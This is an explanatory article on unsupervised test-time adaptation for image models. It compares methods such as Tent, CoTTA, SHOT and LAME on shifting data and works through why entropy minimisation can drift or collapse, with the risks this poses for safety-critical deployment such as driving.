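# How unsupervised test-time adaptation fails on changing data, and whether it can be made safe

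## What test-time adaptation is and why a deployed model might need it

Test-time adaptation (hereafter "adaptation") is a family of machine-learning techniques that change a model while it is in use, using only the inputs it receives, without the correct answers. The usual aim is to recover accuracy when those inputs stop resembling the model's training data. Most of the research concerns image recognition, though *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also covers language models, robotics and healthcare. In the most common form, a program makes a small correction to the model after each handful of inputs and uses the corrected model on the next handful. Adaptation raises a safety concern because the corrections come from the model's own predictions and can make the model worse.

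### A camera in fog and at night

A car's segmentation model, which assigns every pixel of a camera image to a class such as road, person or sky, may be trained on clear days and then have to work in fog or at night. Wang, Fink and colleagues (2022) tested this case in *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation*. They took a model trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street images in good conditions, and ran it on images of fog, night, rain and snow from *ACDC* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2021), a dataset recorded on Swiss roads. They scored it by mean intersection over union, which divides the overlap of the predicted and true regions for each class by the total area they cover, then averages over the classes. With its parameters fixed, the model scored 69.1% in fog and 40.3% at night.

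The operator can leave the model frozen, meaning that its parameters stay fixed in service. Its performance at night will be poor, but the same every night.

Retraining with labels does far better. Sakaridis and colleagues tested a different network, HRNet, which scored 35.3% across the four conditions after training on Cityscapes alone and 75.0% after training on labelled bad-weather images. Training on both sets together gave 74.8% in bad weather and 81.2% on Cityscapes, so the network improved in bad weather without doing worse on clear days. But labelling took 3.3 hours per image on average, or roughly 5,300 hours for the 1,600 training images, which is too slow to help a car that is already in fog.

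The remaining option is to let the model adapt unaided. Wang and colleagues repeated the four conditions ten times and compared the frozen model with one that adapted using Tent and one that adapted using their own method, CoTTA. Tent (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) makes a model more confident in its predictions. CoTTA adds protections against drift.

| Model | Fog, round 1 | Night, round 1 | Fog, round 10 | Night, round 10 |
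|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 69.1 | 40.3 | 69.1 | 40.3 |
| Tent | 69.0 | 40.2 | 61.8 | 29.8 |
| CoTTA | 70.9 | 41.2 | 70.8 | 41.0 |

Tent began level with the frozen model and lost about a quarter of its night score by the end. The comparison is slightly unfair to Tent, which was designed around a type of layer that this network hardly uses. CoTTA held steady, but its average gain over the frozen model was only 1.9 points, while HRNet gained about 40 points from labels. The networks differ, so the gains are not strictly comparable, but the gap is large enough to suggest that adaptation is a stopgap until labels exist and a weak substitute for them afterwards.

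There are still reasons to use test-time adaptation as a stopgap. A supplier may ship a model without its training data, for reasons of privacy, bandwidth or profit, and the device may lack the computing power to reprocess that data. Sometimes the frozen model is too inaccurate to be useful. The gains can also be larger than CoTTA's. In *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026) adapted models that plan a path from camera images. On average across several models, adaptation recovered 36.4% of the path accuracy lost to severe image corruption and reversed 30.0% of the rise in collision rate. Those figures come from recorded drives in which the planner did not steer the car, and the researchers restored the original parameters at the start of each scene.

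### What an update does to a model

A classifier picks one of a fixed set of classes for each input. A segmentation model is a classifier that does this for every pixel. The classifier first computes one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total. If the logits for road, pavement and car at some pixel are 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

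Entropy measures how spread out such probabilities are:

H = −Σ p log p

For this pixel, with natural logarithms, H is 0.83. The maximum for three classes is 1.10, when all are equally likely, and the minimum is 0, when one class has all the probability. Doubling the logits to 4, 2 and 0 changes the probabilities to 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016 and lowers the entropy to 0.44. The model still predicts "road", but with more confidence. Entropy is calculated without the true label, so it falls even if the pixel shows pavement and the prediction has become more wrong.

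Training adjusts the model's parameters, written θ, so as to reduce a loss, a number that is high when the model does badly. The gradient of the loss gives the direction in which a small change of each parameter raises it fastest, and a gradient step moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction:

θ_new = θ − α∇L

Here L is the loss and α, the learning rate, sets the length of the step. The loss is usually an average over a batch, a group of inputs processed together. In ordinary training, the loss compares predictions with correct labels. A deployed model doesn't have those labels, so adaptation needs a loss that can be computed from predictions or inputs alone, most often entropy.

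Many methods change only the batch normalisation layers, which Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced to speed up training. Such a layer takes each internal signal x, subtracts a mean μ, divides by a standard deviation σ, and then applies a scale γ and a shift β:

y = γ(x − μ)/σ + β

During training, μ and σ are statistics of the current batch, while γ and β are parameters the model learns. For deployment, Ioffe and Szegedy replaced the batch statistics with fixed values from the training data because they wanted the output to depend "only on the input, deterministically".

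Tent discards the stored statistics, recomputes μ and σ from each incoming batch, and updates the scales γ and shifts β by gradient steps to reduce the entropy of its predictions. The scales and shifts make up less than 1% of the parameters, so updating them takes little compute. Recomputing the statistics can help a good deal, since a change such as fog affects every image in a similar way and normalising removes part of it. But the prediction for one image now depends on the other images in its batch and, through γ and β, on every image that came before.

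### Kinds of shift and kinds of stream

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (Maharana, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) classifies shifts by what changes in the relation between inputs and labels. In a covariate shift, the inputs look different but their labels stay the same, as when a car is photographed in fog. In a label shift, the classes change in frequency, as when a hospital model trained on equal numbers of healthy and diseased patients is used in a region where the disease is common. In a concept shift, the inputs keep the same distribution but the right answers change. The paper's example is a road surface whose visible features indicate "safe" when dry but "unsafe" when wet.

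Unsupervised adaptation cannot correct for the last kind of change if the inputs have the same distribution as before, because unlabelled inputs then contain no evidence of the change. Nearly all the methods address covariate shift, and most also assume that no new classes appear. A claim that adaptation will handle "changing conditions" should therefore specify which conditions, and explain why the correct answer for a given input stays the same while the distribution of inputs changes.

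The timing of a shift matters as much as its kind. Early research mostly studied a single fixed shift, in which the model starts from its original parameters, adapts to one condition, and the test ends. In a non-stationary stream, the distribution keeps changing. Under continual shift, one condition follows another without warning, and the model carries its altered parameters forward. The change may be abrupt, as when a car leaves a tunnel and the camera overexposes, or gradual, as when dust gathers on a lens. Under recurring shift, old conditions return, which makes it possible to check whether the model still handles them as well as it did before. Tent's fall from 69.0% to 61.8% in fog is such a failure, since the fog images were the same each time.

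The standard test images for image classifiers come from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, about 1.2 million training images and 50,000 validation images. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which consists of 75 corrupted copies of the validation set. Each copy applies one of 15 types of corruption, such as noise, blur, fog or snow, at one of five levels of severity.

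Whether Tent helps or harms can depend on how researchers arrange those copies. In the original Tent experiments, Wang and colleagues reset the model before each copy and reported an error of 44.0%, against 49.9% for recomputing the normalisation statistics alone. In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) joined the 15 corruptions at top severity into one stream and never reset the model. Tent's accuracy was then 15.6%, compared with 18.0% for the frozen model and 31.5% for recomputing the statistics alone. The two experiments used different severities, so their absolute figures can't be compared directly, but the entropy updates helped on separate shifts and did harm on a continuous stream.

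Restoring a model's original parameters before each input stops errors from building up over time, but an individual update can still make the result worse. *Should This Case Be Adapted?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on 230 heart scans. Average accuracy was the same with adaptation as without it, which hid the fact that adaptation made the results worse for 58.7% of the scans.

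### How adaptation differs from its neighbours

Several established practices also deal with shifted data, and their good reputation can make a proposal to adapt at test time seem more credible. They differ in whether labels from the new conditions exist and whether anyone can test the changed parameters before the model uses them.

| Practice | Labels from the new conditions | When parameters change | Testing before use |
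|---|---|---|---|
| Offline domain adaptation | None | Before release | Possible |
| Supervised online learning | Arrive after the predictions | In service | Rarely, but errors soon show |
| Scheduled retraining with review | Usually collected first | Between releases | Required |
| Test-time adaptation | None | In service | Not in the usual form |

Offline domain adaptation trains a model on labelled source data and unlabelled data from the new conditions, then freezes it. It has more data and time than a model adapting in a car, but it still works poorly. When Sakaridis and colleagues used eight such methods to adapt a model from clear to bad weather, only two beat the unadapted model's 38.0%. The best reached 45.7%, less than the 47.1% the same architecture achieved with 100 labelled images.

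Supervised online learning also changes a model while it is in service, but the correct answer becomes known after each prediction, as with a forecast of tomorrow's electricity demand, so the operator can measure the error directly. In scheduled retraining, engineers collect new data, train a new version, and test it before release. Niu and colleagues do not count an improvement as test-time improvement if it becomes available only through a separate offline pipeline. Test-time adaptation has no labels for measuring error and no pause for testing each update before it is used, so operators lack both of the usual ways to catch a bad update.

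### Two meanings of "collapse"

Researchers use "collapse" for two different failures. Press and colleagues apply it to any model whose accuracy falls below that of the same model without adaptation. Others use it for a more drastic failure. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) describes cases in which a model "collapses entirely" and its accuracy drops to near zero. A classifier that gives the same answer to every ImageNet image is right about one time in a thousand. If it is confident in that answer, its predictions also have almost no entropy.

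From here on, "collapse" means only that a model gives one or a few answers to nearly all inputs. A model is "worse than frozen" if its accuracy is lower than the original model's on the same stream. In the driving run, Tent ended up worse than frozen, but its score of 61.8% in fog was far from collapse. The distinction matters because an alarm triggered by repeated answers will catch a collapsed model but may miss one that is only worse than frozen.

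### Which model the evidence describes

Schirmer and colleagues call the source model, which developers trained and approved, p₀, and the models that adaptation produces from it p₁, p₂ and so on. This is difficult for an assessor because only p₀ was tested, while later predictions come from its successors. The driving run contained 16,000 images, counting repeats, so at one update per image, the last prediction came from roughly the 16,000th successor. Maharana and colleagues describe forgetting in this setting as losing the ability to generalise that the source model "was validated to have before deployment".

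A frozen model can still be dangerous. Tests in clear weather give little information about how it performs in fog, and if it cannot detect pedestrians at night, documenting that flaw does not make it safe. But developers can later test it on images of fog, and the result will apply to the model in every car. A test of an adapting model covers only the parameters it had at the time, which depend on the inputs it had received. Two cars can leave the factory with identical parameters, spend a month in different climates, and end up running different models that nobody has tested. The assessor then has to decide what the evidence about p₀ shows about the model that is running now.

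## Choosing an update rule: how a model learns from unlabelled inputs

An update rule specifies which numbers the program changes and what loss it uses to change them. It is the first thing that determines how far a running model can move from the one its developers tested. Some rules change only quantities that the program recalculates for every batch, so a bad batch doesn't affect later ones. Others change every weight in the network. Each rule also depends on an assumption about the stream, and if that assumption is false, the rule can do harm on its first batch.

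### Recomputing the normalisation statistics

The cheapest rule has no loss and leaves every learned parameter alone. It replaces the mean and standard deviation stored in each batch normalisation layer with values computed from the incoming images. Small batches give unreliable estimates, so Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, blended the new values with the stored ones:

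μ = N/(N + n) · μ_train + n/(N + n) · μ_batch

Here n is the number of images in the batch, and the operator chooses N, the number of images the training data counts as. The variance σ² follows the same formula. With N = 16 and a batch of 8, the stored mean gets two-thirds of the weight. With N = 0, the mean and variance come only from the batch, as in Tent.

On ImageNet-C, this raised the average accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, from 39.2% to 48.6% with batches of 8, and to 50.7% when the statistics came from all 50,000 images of a corrupted copy. With N = 0, the network needed about 8 images to match its frozen version and gained little beyond 32. With N = 16, even a single image helped. These are large gains for a method that needs only the ordinary forward pass (the computation that produces predictions) and almost no extra memory. The main drawback is delay, since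 a camera has to collect a batch before the model can predict.

The method assumes that the shift shows up as a change in the mean and variance of the network's internal signals, and that the batch is a fair sample of current conditions. The gains also depend on the network. Recomputing the statistics made results slightly worse for the largest model that Schneider and colleagues tested, which had first been trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images. Vision transformers, now a common type of image model, mostly use layer normalisation, which works within each input and stores no batch statistics. Maharana, Mishra and colleagues therefore conclude in their survey, *Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2026), that these models do not benefit from the method.

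The driving run described earlier used a transformer with a single batch normalisation layer. Recomputing the statistics lowered its average score from 56.7% to 52.0%. The harm was immediate but did not grow, since the scores in the tenth round were identical to those in the first. It would have ended as soon as the operator switched back to the stored values.

### Tent: a gradient step towards confidence

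Tent follows the recomputed statistics with a gradient step on the scales γ and shifts β. In pseudocode, with the simplest form of that step:

```
discard the stored means and standard deviations
for each incoming batch x:
    for each normalisation layer, in order:
        μ, σ   ← mean and standard deviation over this batch
        output ← γ · (input − μ) / σ + β
    p ← softmax(logits)
    return the most probable class for each input
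    H ← average entropy of p over the batch
    γ ← γ − α · ∂H/∂γ
    β ← β − α · ∂H/∂β
```

The program returns its answers before it updates, so an update affects only later batches. The last two lines subtract the gradient to lower H. A diagram in the Tent paper has a plus sign instead, and the survey's equations repeat it, but adding the gradient would make the model less confident with every batch.

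Tent needs batches for the statistics, and also because entropy has a trivial minimum for a single input, which is to give all the probability to whichever class is already most probable. Sharing one set of scales and shifts across many inputs makes that solution harder to reach. Wang and colleagues also tried updating all the parameters with the same loss, but this never improved on the frozen model.

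Updating less than 1% of the parameters saves less memory and computation than one might expect. To find the gradient for a scale in an early layer, the program has to run a backward pass from the loss through all the later layers, which needs many of the intermediate signals from the forward pass. If the network is frozen, the program can discard those signals as it goes. Tent therefore uses a good deal more memory than prediction alone, and the extra memory grows with the batch size. The backward pass also typically takes as much computation as one or two forward passes.

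The rule assumes that confident predictions are mostly right, and there is some evidence for this. On CIFAR-100-C, a corrupted set of small images in 100 classes, predictions with lower entropy had lower error. But across 75 combinations of corruption and severity, the rank correlation between the change in entropy and the change in the true loss was only 0.22. A classifier of handwritten digits was wrong on 71.3% of photographs of house numbers before Wang and colleagues adapted it to them, so it had few correct predictions to become more confident in. After adaptation, its error rose to 79.8%.

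Tent first became known for its results on short, separate tests, such as the ImageNet-C runs that reset the model for each corrupted copy of the dataset. At the highest severity, Tent cut error from 40.8% to 14.3% on CIFAR-10-C, a similar set with 10 classes, and from 67.2% to 37.3% on CIFAR-100-C. Recomputing the normalization statistics alone cut them to 17.3% and 42.6%. In both CIFAR tests, the model adapted to the test images before making its scored predictions. A car cannot do this because it has to make predictions as images arrive.

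### Training on pseudo-labels

A pseudo-label is a model's own prediction, used as if it were the correct answer. Suppose that one network, the teacher, assigns probabilities p_t to the classes, and another, the student, assigns p_s. The program can train the student on the teacher's top class i (a hard label) or on all the teacher's probabilities (a soft label):

hard: L = −log p_s(i)

soft: L = −Σ p_t log p_s

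Rusak, Schneider and colleagues (2021) note in *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* that the soft loss becomes the entropy if the teacher and the student are the same network at every step. Tent is therefore also a form of self-training. Switching from Tent to pseudo-labels changes how quickly a model's errors feed back into its training, but does not prevent this feedback.

SHOT, which Liang, Hu and Feng (2020) introduced in *Do We Really Need to Access the Source Data?*, tries to improve the labels before using them. It divides the network into a feature extractor, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and a final classifier, which turns that list into a class. The classifier stays frozen. SHOT updates the extractor so that the new images produce features that the old classifier can sort, using a loss with three parts:

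- the entropy of each prediction, as in Tent;
- a diversity term, Σ p̄ log p̄, where p̄ is the average of all the predictions, which is lowest when the model uses every class equally often;
- a hard pseudo-label loss.

To make the pseudo-labels, the program averages the features of the new images for each class, weighting each image by its predicted probability of belonging to that class. It assigns every image to the class with the nearest average, recomputes the averages from those assignments, and assigns the images once more. This is meant to correct errors on images such as one from the second class whose predicted probabilities are 0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Entropy minimisation alone would tend to push that image towards the first class, but its features may be closer to the average for the second.

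Liang and colleagues tested each part of the method on Office-Home, which contains artworks, clip art, product pictures and photographs of 65 kinds of everyday object. The frozen model averaged 60.2% accuracy. Minimising entropy alone lowered this to 55.5%, adding the diversity term raised it to 70.5%, and the full method reached 71.8%. The diversity term produced the largest gain, but it also carries the method's riskiest assumption, because it rewards the model for using all classes equally. That suits a balanced benchmark, but if a motorway camera recorded almost nothing but cars, the term would push the model towards labelling some of them as something else.

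SHOT takes a lot of computation for an adaptation method, because it updates most of the network and makes up to 15 passes over a stored set of new images. The researchers also trained the source model in a particular way to suit SHOT, so adding it to an arbitrary network is not straightforward. Working offline does make SHOT safer in one respect, because an operator with even a small labelled sample can test the adapted model before anyone relies on it.

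Robust pseudo-labelling, the method that Rusak and colleagues propose, accepts that many labels will be wrong and limits their influence. It updates only scales and shifts, like Tent, but uses the loss

L = (1 − p_s(i)^q) / q

with q between 0 and 1. The gradient of this loss equals the gradient of the ordinary hard-label loss multiplied by p_s(i)^q. With q at 0.8, a label to which the student gives a probability of 0.9 keeps 92% of its normal pull, while a label at 0.1 keeps 16%. Labels that the student finds implausible therefore move it less. That helps when the student is right to find them implausible, and slows it down when it isn't.

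Robust pseudo-labelling worked well on fixed shifts. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, it reduced the mean corruption error from the frozen model's 76.7% to 50.5%, compared with 62.2% for recomputed statistics and 51.6% for a tuned form of entropy minimisation. This metric scales a model's errors by those of AlexNet, an older network. Robust pseudo-labelling also helped a model trained on the Instagram images, where recomputing the statistics alone had made no difference. On smaller datasets, entropy minimisation did slightly better.

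The same researchers tested ResNet-50 on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because that model misclassifies them. Adapting on pseudo-labels raised its accuracy from 0% to 0.13%, about what random guessing would give. Pseudo-labels come from the model's own predictions, so the model can't learn anything useful from them if every prediction is wrong.

### CoTTA's slowly averaged teacher

Tent's labels change as fast as the model does. CoTTA slows them down by keeping two adapting copies of the network, both of which start as the source model. For each batch, the program does the following:

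1. It runs the source model to measure its confidence. Low confidence serves as a sign of a large shift.
2. It runs the teacher to get soft pseudo-labels. If confidence is low, it instead averages the teacher's predictions over 32 randomly altered versions of the input, with changes such as blur, noise, flips and different colours.
3. It takes a gradient step on all the student's parameters, using the soft pseudo-label loss.
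4. It moves the teacher slightly towards the student: θ_teacher ← αθ_teacher + (1 − α)θ_student.
5. It returns a small random selection of the student's weights to their source values.

The operator receives the teacher's answers, and the smoothing factor α sets how slowly the teacher changes. Maharana and colleagues give 0.9 as typical, which makes the teacher roughly an average of the last ten versions of the student. At 0.999, it would average roughly the last thousand. A high value protects the teacher from one bad update, but errors that do get in take longer to fade.

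CoTTA needs no special training of the source model and works with any type of layer. Its main drawback is the memory and computation it requires. The device has to store three sets of weights, and an uncertain input takes about 35 forward passes and a backward pass instead of one forward pass. The method also relies on altered copies of an input having the same correct answer, and on averaging to cancel errors. Averaging cancels random errors, but not errors that all the copies share. If fog makes every copy of a lorry image look like a bridge, the averaged prediction will also be a bridge.

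The original tests by Wang and colleagues were harder than Tent's in that the model carried its changes from one corruption to the next. Each CIFAR stream had 10,000 images for each of 15 corruptions, all at the highest severity. The average error rates were as follows.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C error (%) | CIFAR-100-C error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 43.5 | 46.4 |
| Recomputed statistics | 20.4 | 35.4 |
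| Tent, restarted at each new corruption | 18.6 | not reported |
| Tent, never restarted | 20.7 | 60.9 |
| CoTTA | 16.2 | 32.5 |

The restarted version of Tent had information about when the corruption changed, which a deployed camera lacks. Without that information, Tent beat the recomputed statistics on the first three corruptions of the CIFAR-10-C stream, but on only two of the remaining twelve. On CIFAR-100-C, Tent's error reached 90.4% by the last corruption, compared with 33.5% for CoTTA.

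Wang and colleagues also added CoTTA's parts one at a time on CIFAR-10-C. The averaged teacher reduced Tent's 20.7% error to 18.3%, the altered copies brought it to 17.4%, and the random restoration of weights to 16.2%. The first two parts slowed the accumulation of errors by improving the pseudo-labels, but performance still deteriorated along the stream without the restoration.

These streams were still short. The ImageNet-C version had 5,000 images per corruption, and on it Tent, run without restarts, averaged 66.5% error, compared with 72.1% for recomputed statistics and 63.0% for CoTTA. Press and colleagues found that Tent did worse than both the frozen model and recomputed statistics on a stream with ten times as many images per corruption, though the two set-ups differed in other ways too. On even longer streams, CoTTA also ended up worse than the frozen model.

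### Training on an auxiliary task

All the losses so far depend on the model's predictions for its actual task. Test-time training instead gives the network a second task whose labels the program can generate itself. Sun, Wang and colleagues rotated each image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and had the network predict the angle (*Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, 2019). The program chose each rotation, so the label was always correct.

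The network has shared early layers and two branches, one for classification and one for rotation. Developers train both branches together on the labelled source data, minimising the sum of the two losses. After deployment, the program makes a batch of cropped and flipped copies of each incoming image and adjusts the shared layers with ten gradient steps on the rotation loss. It then classifies the image and discards the changes. An online version takes one step per image and keeps the changes.

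This removes wrong pseudo-labels from the loop, but it raises a different question: why should getting better at rotation help with classification? For a small step of size α down the gradient of the rotation loss L_rot, the classification loss L_class changes by about

ΔL_class ≈ −α ∇L_class · ∇L_rot

The step helps if the dot product is positive, meaning that the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. Sun and colleagues derive a condition of this kind for a simplified model. Nobody can check this condition on a deployed model, because computing ∇L_class requires the label. Tent has the same problem, with the entropy gradient in place of the rotation gradient.

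The results on video frames fit this account. Average accuracy was 41.4% for an ordinary network, 42.4% for one trained on both tasks and then frozen, and 45.2% with test-time training. For ships, the method raised accuracy from 66.7% to 77.8%, but for aeroplanes it did not improve on joint training alone. Ships have an obvious right way up, but aeroplanes can appear at many angles, so predicting rotation is a less meaningful task for aeroplanes.

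The online version did better than the standard one on corrupted images, and beat joint training by more than 24 percentage points on three kinds of noise in CIFAR-10-C. The researchers tested it on shuffled images of one corruption at a time, and separately on noise that grew gradually, so these too were short streams with no abrupt changes. The standard version is slow because it runs ten forward and backward passes before each answer, and neither version works unless the model's developers planned for it. Researchers later looked for more informative tasks. *Test-Time Training with Masked Autoencoders (2022)* has the network reconstruct hidden parts of an image. Researchers now also apply test-time training to language models.

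### LAME: correcting the answers and leaving the model alone

LAME, which Boudiaf, Mueller and colleagues introduced in *Parameter-free Online Test-time Adaptation* (2022), changes only the outputs. The frozen model computes features and probabilities for a batch. LAME then adjusts the probabilities so that images with similar features receive similar labels, with a penalty for moving far from the original predictions. Let q_i(k) be the model's probability that image i belongs to class k, let z_i(k) be the adjusted probability, and let w_ij measure how similar images i and j are. Each round computes

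z_i(k) ∝ q_i(k) · exp(Σ_j w_ij z_j(k))

and rescales the results for each image so that they sum to one. The rounds continue until the values settle.

Suppose the model gives a blurred image probabilities of 0.6 for cat and 0.4 for dog, and its two nearest neighbours, each with a similarity of 1, both have a probability of 0.9 for dog. After one round, the blurred image's probability for dog rises to 0.77. This change is probably a correction if the three images are successive frames of the same animal, but it may well be a new error if they show different animals against the same sofa.

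LAME therefore suits streams in which many images in a batch belong to the same class, and it can do harm when the classes are well mixed. It takes little compute because it uses only the similarities within a batch and needs no backward pass. However, it cannot improve the features themselves, so it can't separate a lorry from a bridge when fog has made them look alike to the network.

### Which rules are in use, and what each can damage

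Methods developed since Tent still use entropy minimisation. In their survey, Maharana and colleagues describe it as the basis of most methods for continual adaptation, usually combined with other losses or safeguards. They sort current methods into three families. The first changes the training objective, through entropy, pseudo-labels or parameter restoration. The second restricts updates to certain parameters, such as those in the normalisation layers. The third adds components, such as a teacher or small extra modules. The survey lists SHOT and test-time training as foundations for this work, but its family tree does not include LAME.

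In *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026) compared their method with CoTTA and with several methods based on Tent that select inputs or restrain the updates. They cite plain Tent as an example of a method that does not prevent collapse. Anyone proposing to deploy Tent in its original form would therefore need to explain why their input stream is unusually short or stable.

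For a safety-critical use, it makes sense to begin with rules that carry no changes over to the next batch, and to accept rules that do only if they show a measured benefit. Recomputed statistics and LAME can both give wrong answers, but the next batch starts from the approved parameters. With the other online rules, the operator needs a protected copy of the source values. Restoring that copy also discards anything useful the model has learned, and it can't undo actions people have already taken based on the model's predictions.

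| Rule | What it can damage | Can the operator undo the damage? |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputed statistics | Predictions for the current batch | Yes, by returning to the stored statistics |
| Tent and robust pseudo-labelling | Scales and shifts, and so all later predictions | Yes, with saved scales, shifts and statistics; any momentum in the optimiser must go too |
| SHOT | Most of the network's weights | Yes, with a saved copy; testing before release can prevent the damage |
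| CoTTA | Every weight in both student and teacher | Yes, with the source copy it already stores, but only by restoring both networks |
| Test-time training, standard | The prediction for one input | The program discards the change automatically |
| Test-time training, online | The shared layers, and so all later predictions | Yes, with a saved copy |
| LAME | Labels in the current batch | Yes, by using the model's original outputs |

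## Why learning from one's own predictions can collapse

Entropy is the same for a confident right answer and an equally confident wrong one. A short calculation shows that, as a result, no input can correct its own answer, and a majority of inputs can move the others across the boundary between classes. The trigger in a real network is less clear. Researchers have proposed several explanations, which differ on whether the problem begins before the first update or develops during adaptation.

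### The entropy gradient

Suppose a model chooses between two classes using a single logit z. The probability of the positive class is p = 1/(1 + e^−z), and the model predicts that class when z is above zero. The entropy is H = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). Its derivative with respect to p is log((1 − p)/p), which equals −z, and the derivative of p with respect to z is p(1 − p). Multiplying the two gives

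dH/dz = −z p(1 − p)

Since p(1 − p) is always positive, the gradient has the opposite sign to z, so a descent step moves the logit further from zero. The gradient does not depend on the true label, so if z has the wrong sign, a step along that input's gradient makes the model more confident in its error.

The size of this push is |z| p(1 − p). It is zero at the boundary, peaks at 0.22 when |z| is about 1.54 (82% confidence), and then falls to below 0.0005 at |z| = 10.

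With many classes, the gradient for the logit of class k is

dH/dz_k = −p_k(log p_k + H)

Descent therefore raises the logit of any class whose probability exceeds e^−H and lowers the rest. For the pixel in the first section, with probabilities of 0.665 for road, 0.245 for pavement and 0.090 for car, that threshold is 0.435. A step of size 1 on the logits changes them by +0.283, −0.141 and −0.142. The most probable class always gains the most, so an input's own gradient cannot change its predicted class.

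### Four inputs that share one bias

In practice, the program changes parameters that all inputs share. The simplest case is a single bias b, added to every logit. Take four inputs with logits 2, 1, 1 and −0.5, and suppose that the model classifies all four correctly. With a step size of 1, each update adds the average push to the bias:

b ← b + ¼ Σ z_i p_i(1 − p_i)

| Updates | b | Input 1 | Inputs 2 and 3 | Input 4 | Mean entropy |
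|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000 | 2.000 | 1.000 | −0.500 | 0.548 |
| 1 | 0.121 | 2.121 | 1.121 | −0.379 | 0.533 |
| 2 | 0.253 | 2.253 | 1.253 | −0.247 | 0.515 |
| 3 | 0.395 | 2.395 | 1.395 | −0.105 | 0.494 |
| 4 | 0.545 | 2.545 | 1.545 | 0.045 | 0.471 |

At the first update, the four pushes are 0.210, 0.197, 0.197 and −0.118, so the three positive pushes outweigh the negative one. The fourth input's push weakens as the input nears the boundary, and is only −0.026 at the fourth update. That update moves the input across the boundary, and from then on it pushes in the same direction as the others. Accuracy has dropped from 100% to 75%, while the loss has improved at every step.

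If the fourth input had belonged to the positive class, the same table would show a correction. Entropy minimisation can change an input's answer only through the influence of other inputs, and the change is an improvement only if they move the answer towards the right class.

The rule doesn't always lead to collapse. In this small model, it is stable when the classes are well separated. Suppose half the inputs have logit m and the other half −m, so that their pushes cancel, and something then nudges the bias upwards. If m is above 1.54, the half that moved towards the boundary now pushes harder than the other half, and the bias returns to zero. If m is below 1.54, the classes are too poorly separated, and the bias keeps moving away from zero.

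In the unstable case, the model can end up giving every input the same answer. A completely certain model has zero entropy, the minimum, whether it labels every pixel "road" or labels every pixel correctly. The loss has no term that requires different answers for different inputs. In the four-input example, the mean entropy goes to zero as b grows without limit. Tent's shift parameters β can act similarly, since each adds the same amount to a signal for every input. Once the logits are large, the gradient almost vanishes, so further updates do little to reverse the collapse.

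### How the same rule can settle or fail

A bad minimum can exist without the model ever reaching it. On CIFAR-10-C, Press and colleagues ran Tent on 100 million images without its accuracy falling to chance. To find out what determines whether a model collapses, they built one small enough to analyse. The data are two clouds of points in a plane, one for each class. The classifier has a batch normalisation layer with two adjustable scales, followed by a fixed linear layer. Changing the scales rotates the boundary between the classes.

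The researchers trained the classifier on clean data, then rotated the points by 20 degrees and added noise, most of it roughly at right angles to the line between the classes. They then minimised entropy for 60,000 steps. When the main noise variance was 4, the scales settled at values that gave high accuracy. When it was 25, accuracy rose at first, but the scales then moved past those values towards others with lower entropy and low accuracy. Widely spread noise produces large logits, so the model can become confident by sorting points by their noise instead of their class.

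In this second outcome, the model's accuracy can fall a long way without any class becoming dominant, so it is not collapse in the sense used here. The model always assigns about half the points to each class because the data are symmetric about the origin and the model has no bias term.

The small model also predicts that the scales will keep growing, because larger logits give lower entropy. Press and colleagues found the same growth in every layer of a ResNet-50 that minimised entropy on a long stream of changing corruptions, but it became visible only after accuracy had fallen. They therefore conclude that penalising large weights is not enough to prevent the failure. The late growth also makes weight size a poor warning sign.

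### Clusters that tighten and then drift

In *The Entropy Enigma*, Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) ran Tent on a full-sized network, ResNet-50, for 50,000 steps on several sets of corrupted images. During the run, they measured how tightly the features the network computed for test images clustered, and how far those clusters were from the average features of clean images in each class. They used 16 broad classes to keep the analysis manageable.

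The clusters became tighter in more than 98% of cases, both while accuracy was rising and while it was falling. They stayed near the clean-image averages as accuracy rose, then moved away as it fell. In that later phase, the correlation between the change in distance and the change in accuracy was −0.79. Tight clusters and low entropy are therefore not evidence that adaptation is still working.

The paper compares the process to expectation-maximisation, a standard clustering algorithm that alternates between assigning points to clusters and recalculating the clusters. The points normally stay fixed, but in an adapting network each update also moves them, so a cluster can become tighter while drifting away from the class it started with.

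Another experiment in the paper tested the common explanation that entropy minimisation works by reinforcing correct predictions. The researchers removed every image that the model initially classified correctly from a set of moderately noisy images. They then adapted the model on the rest and tested it on a separate set. Accuracy still rose by 10.5 percentage points, compared with 12.4 when they removed nothing. Even when they removed every image whose true class was among the model's top ten guesses, accuracy rose by 7.9 points.

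This qualifies the lesson from ImageNet-A in the previous section, where adapting on wrong predictions achieved almost nothing. Misclassified images can help if they share something useful with other images, such as the same kind of noise. So whether adaptation fails depends on the pattern of the errors as well as the proportion of pseudo-labels that are wrong.

### Classes that merge before adaptation begins

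In one damaging pattern, errors pile up in a single class, as in the four-input example but on a larger scale. *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (Nielen, Ambekar et al., 2026) argues that this begins before the first update. A shift can push the features of one class across the fixed boundary into another's region, so the frozen model predicts the second class too often. Entropy minimisation then treats the merged group as one cluster and tightens it, which draws in more inputs and worsens the imbalance.

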